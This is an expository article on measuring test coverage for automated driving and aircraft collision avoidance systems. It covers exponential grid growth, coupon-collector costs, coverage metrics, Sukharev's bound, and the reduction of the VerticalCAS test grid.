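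Geographers have worked for decades on a similar difficulty, which they call the modifiable areal unit problem: statistics for areas such as counties depend on where the boundaries lie. In 1979 Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor studied the correlation between the share of elderly people and the share of Republican voters in Iowa's 99 counties. By merging the counties into larger districts in different ways, they could produce correlations almost anywhere between −1 and +1. Geographers distinguish a scale effect, caused by changing the number of areas, from a zoning effect, caused by redrawing the boundaries while keeping the number the same. For bins along one dimension, bin width corresponds to scale and edge placement to zoning.

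Because no statistical formula has removed the problem in geography, researchers repeat an analysis with several sets of boundaries and report how much the result changes, or they use areas that have some meaning for the question. Developers can do the same with almost no extra work, because recalculating coverage doesn't require new tests. For the 60 speeds, reporting coverage of about 99% with 10 km/h bins and 39% with 1 km/h bins would show a reader how closely spaced the tests were. However, developers often draw the bins themselves and could choose ones that raise the figure, whereas geographers usually inherit their boundaries from a government.

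## Why full coverage grows exponentially with the number of attributes

Redrawing the bins of one attribute moves a coverage percentage, but adding attributes can put 100% joint coverage out of reach. Suppose an ODD has d attributes with k bins each. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of bins, so every attribute multiplies it by k:

number of cells = k^d

| Attributes | 3 bins each | 5 bins each | 10 bins each |
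|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 729 | 15,625 | 1 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 95 trillion | 100 billion billion |

Narrower bins also increase the number of cells, and the effect is larger with more attributes. Halving the width of every bin doubles k, so the number of cells rises from k^d to (2k)^d, a factor of 2^d. In the earlier example with rain, sun elevation and speed, this would turn 144 cells into 1,152. With ten attributes, it multiplies the count by 1,024, and with twenty, by about a million.

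If conditions stay constant during each test, N tests can fill at most N cells, so full coverage of d attributes with k bins each is possible only if k is no larger than N^(1/d). A million tests are enough for ten bins on each of six attributes, or three bins on each of ten. They are not enough for even two bins on each of twenty attributes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a tool that generates simulated driving tests, gives the same count for yes-or-no attributes, with n attributes requiring 2^n tests.

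If every attribute has k bins, k well-chosen tests can hit every bin of every attribute, however many attributes there are. With ten bins per attribute, ten such tests give 100% per-attribute coverage, but their joint coverage is 1% for three attributes and one cell in a billion for ten. The gap between the two figures widens with each added attribute.

Researchers in automated driving call this problem scenario space explosion. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 and discusses it and coverage as open issues.

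### Designed tests and random tests

On a test track or in a simulator, a developer can choose the conditions and place one test in each cell, so filling M cells takes M tests. On public roads the developer can't choose the weather, and many simulation campaigns use random conditions. Some tests then fall in cells that earlier tests covered.

Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after collectors who buy packets without knowing which card is inside. Chip designers faced this problem before car makers did, and EEJournal (2011) used baseball cards to explain why random inputs take so long to cover every function of a chip.

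The average number of random tests follows from a short argument that Pandey (2020), in *The mean and variance in coupons required to complete a collection*, sets out. If m of the M cells are full and all cells are equally likely, the next test hits a new cell with probability (M − m)/M. The average wait for a new cell is therefore M/(M − m) tests. Adding up the waits from m = 0 to m = M − 1 gives

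average number of tests = M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) ≈ M × (ln M + 0.577)

The waits get longer as the grid fills, so stopping short of 100% saves a great deal.

| Share of cells covered | Random tests for 1,000 cells | Random tests for 1 million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 693 | 693,000 |
| 90% | 2,298 | 2.3 million |
| 99% | 4,557 | 4.6 million |
| 100% | 7,485 | 14.4 million |

In the thousand-cell grid, covering the last ten cells takes about 2,900 tests, more than covering the first 900. In the million-cell grid, covering the last 1% of cells takes about two thirds of all the tests.

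Most of these tests land in cells that have already been hit. A result in *Equal probabilities maximize the expected deficit* (Doumas and Spektor, 2026) implies that when the last of a thousand equally likely cells gets its first hit, only about 7.5 cells on average have exactly one hit. All the others have two or more. The number of tests needed to fill the grid also varies between campaigns. By Pandey's variance formula, its standard deviation for a thousand cells is about 1,280 tests. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of filling the grid would have to plan for about 9,900.

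Random testing makes the exponential growth only slightly worse. Since M = k^d, ln M is d × ln k, so the ratio of random to designed tests needed for full coverage grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. With ten bins per attribute, this ratio rises from 7.5 for three attributes to 23.6 for ten, while the number of cells rises ten-million-fold.

These figures assume all cells are equally likely, which is the best case. Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues (2015) proved in *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem* that, after any given number of draws, the chance of having collected every required coupon is highest when those coupons are equally likely. Their proof allows for draws that never count, such as tests in combinations the developer has excluded. If 60% of random tests fell into excluded combinations, the campaign would take 2.5 times as long.

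Two cells are enough to show how much a rare one costs. If their probabilities are p and 1 − p, Pandey's general formula gives an average of

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

tests to hit both. That is 3 tests when the cells are equally likely, about 10 when the rarer one has a probability of 10%, and about 100 when it has a probability of 1%. The rarer cell soon accounts for almost the whole cost.

A combination of rare conditions is much rarer than any one of them. Suppose three independent attributes have ten bins each, and the rarest bin of each comes up 1% of the time. The cell that combines the three rarest bins has a probability of one in a million, so random testing takes a million tests on average to reach it. If all 1,000 cells were equally likely, covering the whole grid would take 7,485 tests on average. Real attributes are seldom independent. Low sun and heavy rain, for example, may occur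 together even less often than their separate frequencies suggest.

Simulated data can be just as uneven. The 1.97 million rows that Stefani and colleagues analysed filled only 6,455 of their 192,000 cells. If the rows had fallen independently and evenly across the cells, only about seven cells would have stayed empty.

### The curse of dimensionality

Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s, in his work on dynamic programming. This method finds the best decision for every state a system can be in, and in its basic form it stores a value for each state in a table. If each state variable has 100 levels, the table has ten thousand entries for two variables and a trillion for six. Bellman's problem was that the computer memory needed grows as k^d, just as the number of tests needed for full coverage does.

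People now also use the phrase for the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, which differs from what two or three dimensions suggest. Rescale every attribute so that its range runs from 0 to 1. The ODD, if it has no exclusions, becomes a cube with d dimensions and a volume of 1. A point is near the edge of the ODD if at least one attribute is within 5% of either end of its range. For speeds from 0 to 120 km/h, this means below 6 or above 114. A point avoids the edge only if every attribute lies in the middle 90% of its range, and the share of the cube where this happens is 0.9^d. So

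share near an edge = 1 − 0.9^d

| Attributes | Share of the cube near an edge | Share with every attribute in the middle half of its range | Share inside the largest ball that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 27% | 12.5% | 52% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.0001% | 0.000002% |

With twenty attributes, almost nine tenths of the ODD's volume has at least one condition close to its limit, so the region near the edge is much larger than the interior. With ten attributes, tests that keep every attribute in the middle half of its range explore only about a thousandth of the volume.

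In ten dimensions, the centre of the unit cube is 0.5 from each face but 1.58 from each corner. The last column of the table shows that almost all the cube's volume lies towards the corners, outside the largest ball that fits inside it. A test that sets every attribute to the middle of its range is therefore far from nearly all the other conditions the ODD allows.

All these shares are fractions of volume, so they don't reflect how often conditions occur. A car may spend 99% of its time in a tiny part of the cube, and that part matters most for estimating how often the car will fail in service. But joint coverage gives every cell the same weight, so a developer who promises full joint coverage commits to testing mostly edge cases.

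### Measuring coverage without bins

The formula k^d counts bins. Several coverage measures don't use bins, but each requires some other choice.

| Measure | What it reports | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | the size of the largest gap between tests | how to scale the attributes against each other, and how to measure a gap |
| Discrepancy | how unevenly the tests are spread | which shapes to compare, and what counts as even |
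| Convex hull | the volume of the smallest shape without dents that encloses all tests | the domain and the scale of each attribute |
| Union of spheres | the volume within a set distance of a test | the radius |
| Kernel density | an estimate of how thickly the tests lie at each point | the bandwidth and the lowest acceptable density |

Dispersion is the greatest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest test. Lower is better, and no value corresponds to 100%. Computing it requires choosing how many kilometres per hour count as the same distance as one millimetre of rain. A common choice is to divide each attribute by the length of its range, but then the dispersion changes whenever a range does. Dispersion also depends only on the largest gap, so a test set with one large gap can score the same as a set with fifty gaps of that size.

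Paracosm measures coverage by the volume of the largest box that contains no tests, which is a variant of dispersion. Majumdar and colleagues tried it on a simulated car with a pedestrian stepping into the road. They varied the pedestrian's walking speed from 2 to 10 m/s and the car's distance at that moment from 30 to 60 metres. With 100 random tests, the largest empty box covered 9.2% of the parameter space. With 100 tests from a Halton sequence, a deterministic rule that spreads points out evenly, it covered 4.1%, about the size of a box of 2 m/s by 5 metres.

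The car failed 7 of the random tests and 10 of the Halton tests, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the researchers dropped 15 of the Halton tests and used the remaining runs to search around the worst collisions, the car failed 20 tests, while dispersion, the size of the largest gap, stayed almost the same at 4.3%. Dispersion is therefore a poor predictor of how many failures a set of tests will find.

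Measuring gaps by volume also makes them look smaller as attributes are added. With two attributes, an empty square covering 4% of the area spans 20% of each range. With ten attributes, an empty cube with 4% of the volume spans 72% of each range, and with twenty it spans 85%. A developer could therefore keep reporting a 4% gap as attributes were added, even as the gap grew to span most of every range.

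Discrepancy is the largest difference, over many boxes, between the share of tests inside a box and the box's share of the volume. The usual version, star discrepancy, uses only boxes with one corner at the minimum of every attribute. For 100 points, Dang (2018) gave values of 0.048 for a Faure sequence, 0.05 for a Halton sequence and 0.1 for a computer's ordinary random numbers. *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems* describes an algorithm that uses star discrepancy to steer a simulation. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification* (2017) lists star discrepancy, dispersion and the count of grid cells among the existing coverage measures for systems that combine software with physical machinery.

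Reading discrepancy as a measure of gaps can mislead a developer. Suppose nine tests combine speeds of 20, 60 and 100 km/h with three rain intensities spaced the same way. If a gap is measured by the largest difference along any single attribute, no other nine tests leave a smaller worst gap. Yet a very thin box around 60 km/h has almost no volume and contains a third of the tests, so the discrepancy over all boxes is at least 0.33. LaValle (2020) makes this point about grids in general in *Relating dispersion and discrepancy*.

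Low discrepancy does guarantee low dispersion, but the guarantee fades as attributes are added. LaValle gives the inequality

dispersion ≤ discrepancy^(1/d)

where the discrepancy is over all boxes. If it is 0.05, the worst gap is at most 0.22 of a range with two attributes. With five attributes the limit is 0.55, which is useless, because a single test in the centre already achieves 0.5.

The convex hull is the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around all the tests. Dividing its volume by that of the domain gives a true percentage with no radius or threshold to set. However, four tests at the corners of a rectangle of speed and rain score 100%, and as Stefani and colleagues note, further tests inside the hull add nothing. Because the hull has no dents, it can also span a region that the ODD excludes, such as high speeds in heavy rain.

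For this reason, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) reports the hull's share of the area together with two statistics about local gaps. It states that the three must be read together and that there is no universal metric of space-filling.

With more attributes, the hull needs more tests to enclose the whole cube and takes longer to compute. It needs a test at every corner, and d attributes give 2^d corners, or about a million for twenty attributes. Computing the hull of n tests takes on the order of n^(d/2) steps, according to *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2019), or a million billion steps for 1,000 tests and ten attributes.

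The union-of-spheres metric depends heavily on the radius of the spheres. If the radius is a tenth of each attribute's range, the spheres around 32 tests have enough volume to fill a two-attribute domain, provided that they don't overlap or extend beyond it. Three attributes need 239 tests, and ten need 3.9 billion. Some spheres do extend beyond the domain, which is one way coverage can exceed 100%. In ten dimensions, 89% of the spheres around uniformly random tests would do so. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) uses ellipsoids instead, and counts a region as covered if the local density of scenarios is above a minimum. This avoids dividing the space in advance, but someone must still choose the minimum density.

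Kernel density estimation places a smooth hump over each test and adds up the humps. Tests are sparse where the total is low. Hirschle and colleagues compared this method with the hull and the spheres in 2024. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle's group preferred it because it works better with many dimensions and shows where tests are sparse.

The width of the hump, or bandwidth, determines which gaps remain visible. Suppose a developer has spread tests evenly from 0 to 50 and from 70 to 120 km/h, with none in between. With bell-shaped humps whose standard deviation is 10 km/h, the estimate at 60 km/h is 32% of the true density on either side. With a standard deviation of 20 km/h, it is 61%. If the developer counts a speed as covered when the estimate is above half the true density, 60 km/h counts as covered at the second bandwidth, although no test came within 10 km/h of it.

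The better scaling presumably refers to computing time, because the number of tests needed still grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With the best bandwidth, the average squared error of a kernel estimate from N tests on d attributes shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4 + d)). Ignoring constants, matching the accuracy of 100 tests on one attribute takes about 400,000 tests on ten attributes and 4 billion on twenty.

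### Sukharev's bound

For dispersion, a bound by the mathematician A. G. Sukharev shows that removing the bins does not remove the exponential count. Let the distance between two conditions be their largest difference along any single attribute, as a share of its range. If every point of the domain is within a distance δ of some test, then the cubes of side 2δ around the N tests must fill the whole domain. Each cube has a volume of (2δ)^d, so N × (2δ)^d must be at least 1, and therefore

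N ≥ (1/(2δ))^d

If k = 1/(2δ), the minimum number of tests is k^d, which is also the number of cells in a grid with k bins per attribute. Even without binning, a developer who wants every condition to be within 5% of a tested one on every attribute at once needs at least 10 tests for one attribute, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten, the same numbers as with ten bins per attribute.

Sukharev's own version is slightly stronger. *Making good grids* (LaValle, 2020) gives it as

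δ ≥ 1 / (2 × ⌊N^(1/d)⌋)

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The best arrangement divides the domain into equal cubes and puts a test at the centre of each, and any tests left over make no difference to the worst gap. With a million tests and ten attributes, N^(1/d) is 3.98, which rounds down to 3, so the worst gap is at least a sixth of a range. With twenty attributes it rounds down to 1, and the worst gap is at least half a range. By this measure, a million tests do no better than a single test in the centre. The corners of the cube show why. A test can be less than half a range away from only one corner, and there are more than a million corners.

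The bound also holds for straight-line distance, which is never shorter than the largest difference along any one attribute. LaValle prefers to use the largest difference because it is very hard to optimise the arrangement of points for straight-line distance. Even in three dimensions, nobody knows the best arrangement for most numbers of points.

Random tests leave slightly larger gaps than the best arrangement. *Convex Regression at Scale* (2026) proves that the largest gap left by n evenly distributed random points is typically at most of order (log n / n)^(1/d). Without the logarithm, this would match Sukharev's rate. The logarithm has the same cause as the ln M in the coupon collector's problem, since random sampling always leaves some part of the domain untested for a long time.

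Better placement therefore helps less as attributes are added. *Coverage-Based Designs Improve Sample Mining and Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2018) compared several methods of spacing points well apart in two to eight dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the achievable spacing fell rapidly and the methods became harder to tell apart. In tens of dimensions, the paper's method is expected to lose its advantage over a conventional one unless the number of samples grows exponentially.

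The bound does not apply to the volume that Paracosm reports. If the number of random tests is proportional to d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, every box with a volume above ε probably contains a test. This growth is mild only because a box of fixed volume spans more of each attribute's range as d increases. If the developer limits the gap along each attribute, the number of tests needed again grows exponentially with d.

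### When fewer tests are enough

Sukharev's bound concerns the domain and the tests, and does not depend on the system under test. A developer who knows something about the system may need far fewer tests.

Often only a few attributes act together. Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with ten bins each, but they affect the car in five separate pairs, such as rain with speed and sun elevation with the camera's heading. Every combination that matters then fits in five grids of 100 cells, for a total of 500 cells instead of 10 billion. One test can cover a cell in each grid, so 100 designed tests could be enough. If the developer knows that failures involve at most three attributes, but not which ones, the tests must include every combination of values for every three attributes (3-way coverage). By the argument in *Paracosm*, about 100 random tests have a 95% chance of achieving this coverage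 for twenty yes-or-no attributes, whose full grid has over a million cells.

Sukharev's grid, the arrangement with the lowest dispersion, is a poor choice when only a few attributes matter. With three values for each of ten attributes, it contains 59,049 tests but only three speeds (20, 60 and 100 km/h). If the car failed only between 70 and 90 km/h, whatever the other conditions, none of these tests would detect the failure. The same number of random tests would include nearly 10,000 in that range. Random tests over ten attributes are also random tests over any one, two or three of them, so they suit a developer who suspects that few attributes matter but doesn't know which.

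Smooth behaviour can also reduce the number of tests needed. If the car's safety margin changes only slowly with the conditions, a test that passes comfortably gives evidence about conditions some distance away, so the bins can be wider. Moderate smoothness reduces k but does not change the exponent d. Going from ten bins to five on each of ten attributes cuts the number of cells from 10 billion to 9.8 million, which is still too many for most simulators and any test track.

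Smoothness stops the growth only if most attributes have so little effect that one bin is enough for each. If speed and rain need ten bins each and the other eight attributes need one each, the grid has 100 cells. If those eight need just two bins each, it has 25,600. To justify giving an attribute one bin, a developer has to show that it hardly matters anywhere in the ODD, including in combination with the others. Varying it in a few ordinary conditions isn't enough, because a wet road may have no effect on a car at 30 km/h but a large effect at 110 km/h.

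## Shrinking the grid by grouping, fixing and excluding

Because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes, developers usually shrink the grid before testing. They can group attributes, fix an attribute to a single bin, exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless, or test parts of the system separately. Each method reduces the number of tests by assuming something about the system or its surroundings, and the coverage percentage is the same whether or not that assumption is true.

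Grouping replaces several attributes with one. *From High-Dimensional Spaces* (Stefani and colleagues, April 2026) suggests combining the type and intensity of precipitation. If the type is none, rain or snow, and the intensity is light, moderate or heavy, there are nine combinations. Dry weather has no intensity, so only seven can occur, and a single attribute with those seven values loses no information. A developer who also merges rain with snow has four values left (dry, light, moderate and heavy), but is assuming that heavy snow affects the car in the same way as heavy rain. The paper recommends checking this assumption with a sensitivity analysis, or by temporarily splitting the group again to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears.

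Fixing an attribute means giving it one bin. In the earlier example with 144 cells, fixing sun elevation leaves 36. If the car will drive only when the sun is above 45 degrees, the developer has narrowed the ODD, and full coverage of the 36 cells supports a claim about those conditions. If the car will also drive at sunrise, the developer is assuming that the sun's position makes no difference.

Exclusion removes individual cells. Some combinations, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, are physically impossible, which justifies leaving them out. Excluding a combination as harmless is harder to justify, because it requires knowing how the system will behave there, which is what the tests are meant to find out. Developers may also want to drop combinations that are merely rare. Stefani and colleagues point out that statistical models of how attributes occur together, such as copulas and Bayesian networks,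 don't remove any cells by themselves. They can show which cells have a negligible probability, but dropping those cells relaxes the completeness requirement, so the certification authority has to agree.

### VerticalCAS: from 55 million cells to 76,416

The April paper applies fixing and exclusion to VerticalCAS, an open-source research model of a future aircraft collision avoidance system. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe how it works in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The system is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 ft of each other vertically and 500 ft horizontally. Once a second it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more". The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder. An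 optimisation produces a table that scores every advisory in every state, and neural networks then compress the table from 1.22 GB to 103 KB.

The system has five inputs, which Stefani and colleagues used as the attributes of the ODD.

| Attribute | Range | Bins | Bins after fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
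| Intruder's vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0–60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells

and fixing two attributes leaves

100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells

The researchers fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in their simulated encounters. They fixed the previous advisory because it serves to keep successive advisories consistent and doesn't describe the aircraft's positions or motion. These two decisions removed 99.7% of the cells. The paper's abstract reports only the later reduction, in which exclusions removed 60% of the remaining cells.

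The first exclusion concerns encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in time. The ownship climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s. Since the intruder stays level, the vertical gap can't shrink faster than that. With τ seconds left until closest approach, it can shrink by at most 53.3τ ft, so a gap wider than 100 + 53.3τ ft can't fall below 100 ft in time. The ODD itself ends at 1,500 ft, so the widest gap that needs testing, in feet, is

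h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

Ten seconds before closest approach, this is 633 ft. With more than about 26 seconds left, the bound excludes nothing.

The second exclusion removes encounters in which the aircraft are diverging because the ownship is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing.

Applying both rules at the midpoint of each cell reproduces the published total. The altitude and time bins form 6,000 pairs, of which 4,776 are within the bound. For each pair, 16 of the 32 vertical rates bring the aircraft closer together. That leaves 4,776 × 16 = 76,416 of the 192,000 cells, or 39.8%.

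### Why coverage fell

Stefani and colleagues then counted the cells that contained data from their earlier simulations. The last column follows from the other two.

| | Before the exclusions | After the exclusions | In the excluded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 | 115,584 |
| Cells with data | 6,455 | 2,001 | 4,454 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% | 3.85% |
| Empty cells | 185,545 | 74,415 | 111,130 |

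An exclusion raises coverage only if it removes a smaller share of the hits than of the cells. These exclusions removed 60% of the cells but 69% of the hits, so coverage fell. This is probably because a collision avoidance system makes aircraft diverge when it works, so the simulated aircraft spent much of their time in cells that the second rule removes. Less work remains despite the lower percentage, because the number of empty cells fell by more than half.

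Neither percentage applies to the original grid, which has 32 × 9 = 288 cells for each of the 192,000 in the smaller grid. The intruder's rate never varied, so the data can fill only one of its 32 bins. Even if each of the 6,455 cells had occurred with all nine previous advisories, the data would fill only 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 of the 55,296,000 original cells, or about 0.1%. If each had occurred with only one previous advisory, the figure would be about 0.01%.

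A shortage of data doesn't explain these figures, since 1.97 million independent, evenly spread rows would have filled nearly all of the 192,000 cells. Some rows may lie outside the grid's ranges, but if only a tenth were inside, they would still cover 64% of the cells. About 6,600 independent, evenly spread rows within those ranges would hit 6,455 cells, so out-of-range rows could explain the low coverage only if they made up more than 99% of the file.

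Correlation between rows is a better explanation. Each encounter traces a continuous path through the grid, so neighbouring rows usually fall in the same cell or the next one. An encounter that runs from 60 seconds down to zero without leaving the grid crosses every time bin and hits at least 60 cells. About 108 such encounters with no cells in common could therefore produce all 6,455 hits, however many rows the simulator logged for each. Encounters that begin in similar positions add fewer new cells because their paths overlap.

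Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage, since they hadn't designed these scenarios to cover the ODD. They consider the main result to be the list of empty cells, which a developer can turn into new scenarios. They caution that equal weights can direct testing towards improbable conditions, and that covering the inputs doesn't guarantee coverage of the network's internal representation, where very different inputs may end up close together. A test can also run through a fault without revealing it, because a fault shows only if it corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches an output. They haven't tried grouping, because the five attributes didn't require it, and their method doesn't yet handle categories with no natural order.

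### Dangerous cells among those removed

The paper's strongest claim, that the reduction loses no combination that matters for safety, isn't quite true even when the intruder flies level. For example, the cell with a gap of 120 to 150 ft and 0 to 1 second left drops out if judged at its midpoint, where the gap is 135 ft and the bound is 127 ft. But the cell also contains a gap of 125 ft with one second left, which an ownship closing at 3,200 ft/min would reduce to 72 ft. If the researchers did judge cells by their midpoints, as the matching total suggests, judging them by their most dangerous corner instead would restore 1,088 cells.

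The rule about diverging aircraft has a similar gap. Two aircraft 50 ft apart and separating at 5 ft/s will be 65 ft apart three seconds later, still within the 100 ft limit. If vertical rates stay constant, the midpoints of 474 of the excluded cells also end within that limit. These are a tiny share of the 115,584 cells, but they include some of the closest encounters in the grid.

The rule also assumes that diverging aircraft will keep diverging, which depends on the system's instructions to the pilot. A faulty network could instruct a descending ownship to climb back towards the intruder, and no test would reveal this if the developer had excluded all the cells where it could happen.

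More cells matter once the intruder can manoeuvre. If it can also climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the gap can close twice as fast. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the altitude bound must then use the sum of the two rates. The bound would reach 1,500 ft with 13 seconds left instead of 26, and half of the altitude and time pairs it originally removed would return to the grid. The ownship's rate would also no longer be enough to tell whether the aircraft were diverging. For example, an intruder descending at 2,000 ft/min gets closer to an ownship below it that is descending at 1,000 ft/min, but the rule would exclude the encounter as harmless.

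Even the 3,200 ft/min limit is a choice. The original VerticalCAS covers rates up to 6,000 ft/min, at which an ownship could close a gap of 1,100 ft in ten seconds, compared with 633 ft in the April study.

Studies in this field often assume that the intruder flies level. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses of the real system that inspired VerticalCAS for severely restricting what the intruder could do. They proved that if the intruder is less manoeuvrable, then after a safe advisory the ownship can always find a path that avoids a near miss. Real intruders will manoeuvre, as they note, so any report of coverage for level intruders should state that restriction.

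Fixing the previous advisory is harder to defend, because that advisory directly affects the system's output. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine separate networks, one for each previous advisory. According to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), the previous advisory also determines which advisories the system may issue next. A developer who fixed it could therefore report 100% coverage after hitting all 76,416 cells with only one of the nine networks.

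*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber et al., 2024) gives evidence that this matters. It combined a mathematical model of the encounter with a tool that analyses a network over whole regions of inputs, so its results don't depend on sampling. For level intruders, it tested eight of the nine previous advisories, leaving out "clear of conflict". The networks were safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend" but unsafe after the other six, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the system had advised a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min and then advised a descent, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

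When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two advisories that had been safe. Their search wasn't exhaustive, and they treated the advised rates as relative to the intruder's. Some of the unsafe states may also never arise in flight. Julian and Kochenderfer proved smaller VerticalCAS networks safe against level intruders, but only for bounded accelerations and encounters that start at the limits of the system's range. Their proof covered all nine networks, so it doesn't support reducing the previous advisory to one bin.

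Restoring the previous advisory would keep the grid manageable, at 76,416 × 9 = 687,744 cells. The 2,001 hits would cover between 0.3% and 2.6% of them, depending on which advisories came before. The developer could also restore the intruder's vertical motion by grouping the two vertical rates into their difference, which alone determines how the vertical gap changes. This needs 64 bins of 200 ft/min instead of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. But a network that receives the two rates separately may respond differently to pairs with the same difference, so the developer would have to check whether it does.

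### Checking every point of the table

Four months later, an overlapping group at the German Aerospace Center kept the full grid, including the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained nine new networks and compared each with the original table at all 4,053,465 of its points (65 × 39 × 39 × 41), or 36.5 million points across the nine networks. On average, the networks gave the table's advisory at 97.77% of the points. The researchers stored the remaining 800,000 or so in a separate lookup table, which overrides the network at those points.

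This was practical because each test is a single query to a network instead of a simulated encounter. The combined system answers a query in about 46 microseconds on a workstation's processor, so one query for each of the 55,296,000 cells in the April grid would take about 43 minutes. A grid far too large for simulated flights can therefore be small enough for testing the network alone.

But the result is narrower than a simulation's. It shows that the system agrees with the table, including any mistakes in the table. It also applies only at the table's points, and the software rounds every real state to the nearest point before looking up the advisory. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous space between the points to future work. They estimate that a grid for the full specification of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states per network.

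### Testing parts of the system separately

Engineers of automated cars have tried to avoid large grids by testing perception, planning and braking separately. *Functional Decomposition Approach* (Amersbach, 2020), a doctoral dissertation at TU Darmstadt, develops this method. The method divides the driving function into independent layers, assigns each attribute to the layers it affects, and sets pass criteria for each layer.

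In the 144-cell example, suppose that rain and sun elevation affect only the cameras, while speed affects only the brakes. The developer can then test the cameras in 3 × 4 = 12 cells and the brakes in 12, for a total of 24. If speed also affects the cameras, testing the cameras takes all 144 cells and the total rises to 156, which is more than the 144 needed to test the whole car. A developer who wrongly assumed that speed didn't affect the cameras would miss the earlier example's lane-marking fault, which appears only at high speed.

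Realistic grids are large enough to need some such method. *Which Scenarios Need to be Tested to Ensure Automated Driving Safety*, by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, cites an estimate by Amersbach and Hermann Winner of about 8 × 10²³ combinations for a single scenario in which another car cuts in. That is nearly as many as 24 attributes with ten bins each would produce.

Amersbach and Winner estimated in 2019 that decomposition makes t-way test suites, which cover every combination of t attributes at a time, 20 to 130 times smaller. For nine motorway scenarios, a 3-way suite shrank from 6.8 million tests to about 50,000, and a 10-way suite from 6.7 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹³. These factors don't apply to the 8 × 10²³ combinations.

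The savings come partly from giving each layer fewer attributes and from sharing perception tests between similar scenarios. They also depend on assuming that simpler parts need a lower t, because their failures involve fewer conditions at once. Lowering t by one saves about a factor of ten, but Amersbach and Winner had no data on how many conditions combine to cause failures in automated driving. They also chose the bins by judgement and left open whether separate tests can fully replace tests of the complete car.

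One reason for doubt is that the pass criteria have to fit together. Suppose the cameras must detect an obstacle at 80 metres and the brakes must stop the car within 80 metres. Both can pass their tests, but the car will hit the obstacle if it takes half a second to start braking.

In their own application, Weber and colleagues reduced the number of tests by a factor of 45 for 3-way suites and 30 for 10-way suites. They called the remaining number challenging, and 10-way coverage still required 3 × 10¹² tests. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) found a gap of about one order of magnitude between the number of scenarios needed to replace distance-based testing and the number that developers could feasibly simulate. Decomposition might close this gap if its assumptions hold.

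### Micro-ODDs

A developer can also divide the ODD and test one small piece at a time. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes earlier automotive work that used these pieces, called micro-ODDs, to limit safety-relevant parameters and link them to validation tests. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich rail yard.

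Their micro-ODD covered only a locomotive moving from one particular track to another between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., under a clear sky with little wind. To avoid listing every object that might lie on the rails, the researchers represented all obstacles by cubes, assuming that the locomotive only has to detect whether something is in its path, not identify it. The cubes' edges ranged from zero (no obstacle) to 3 metres, in steps of half a metre. Eight variations of four scenarios, each with seven cube sizes, made 56 test runs.

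The locomotive generally stopped for cubes smaller than 2 metres on its track. Detection became intermittent at 2 metres and failed at 2.5 and 3 metres, although a 3-metre cube is about the size of a freight wagon. The researchers traced this to the default settings of the software that groups laser-scanner points into objects. A developer who had fixed obstacle size to one bin and tested only the smallest cube, assuming it was the hardest to see, would have missed the failure.

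The tests also found faults unrelated to obstacle size. The locomotive could stop for an obstacle on a neighbouring track because its digital map described 1.5 km of curved track with only 27 points. When nothing was in its way, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

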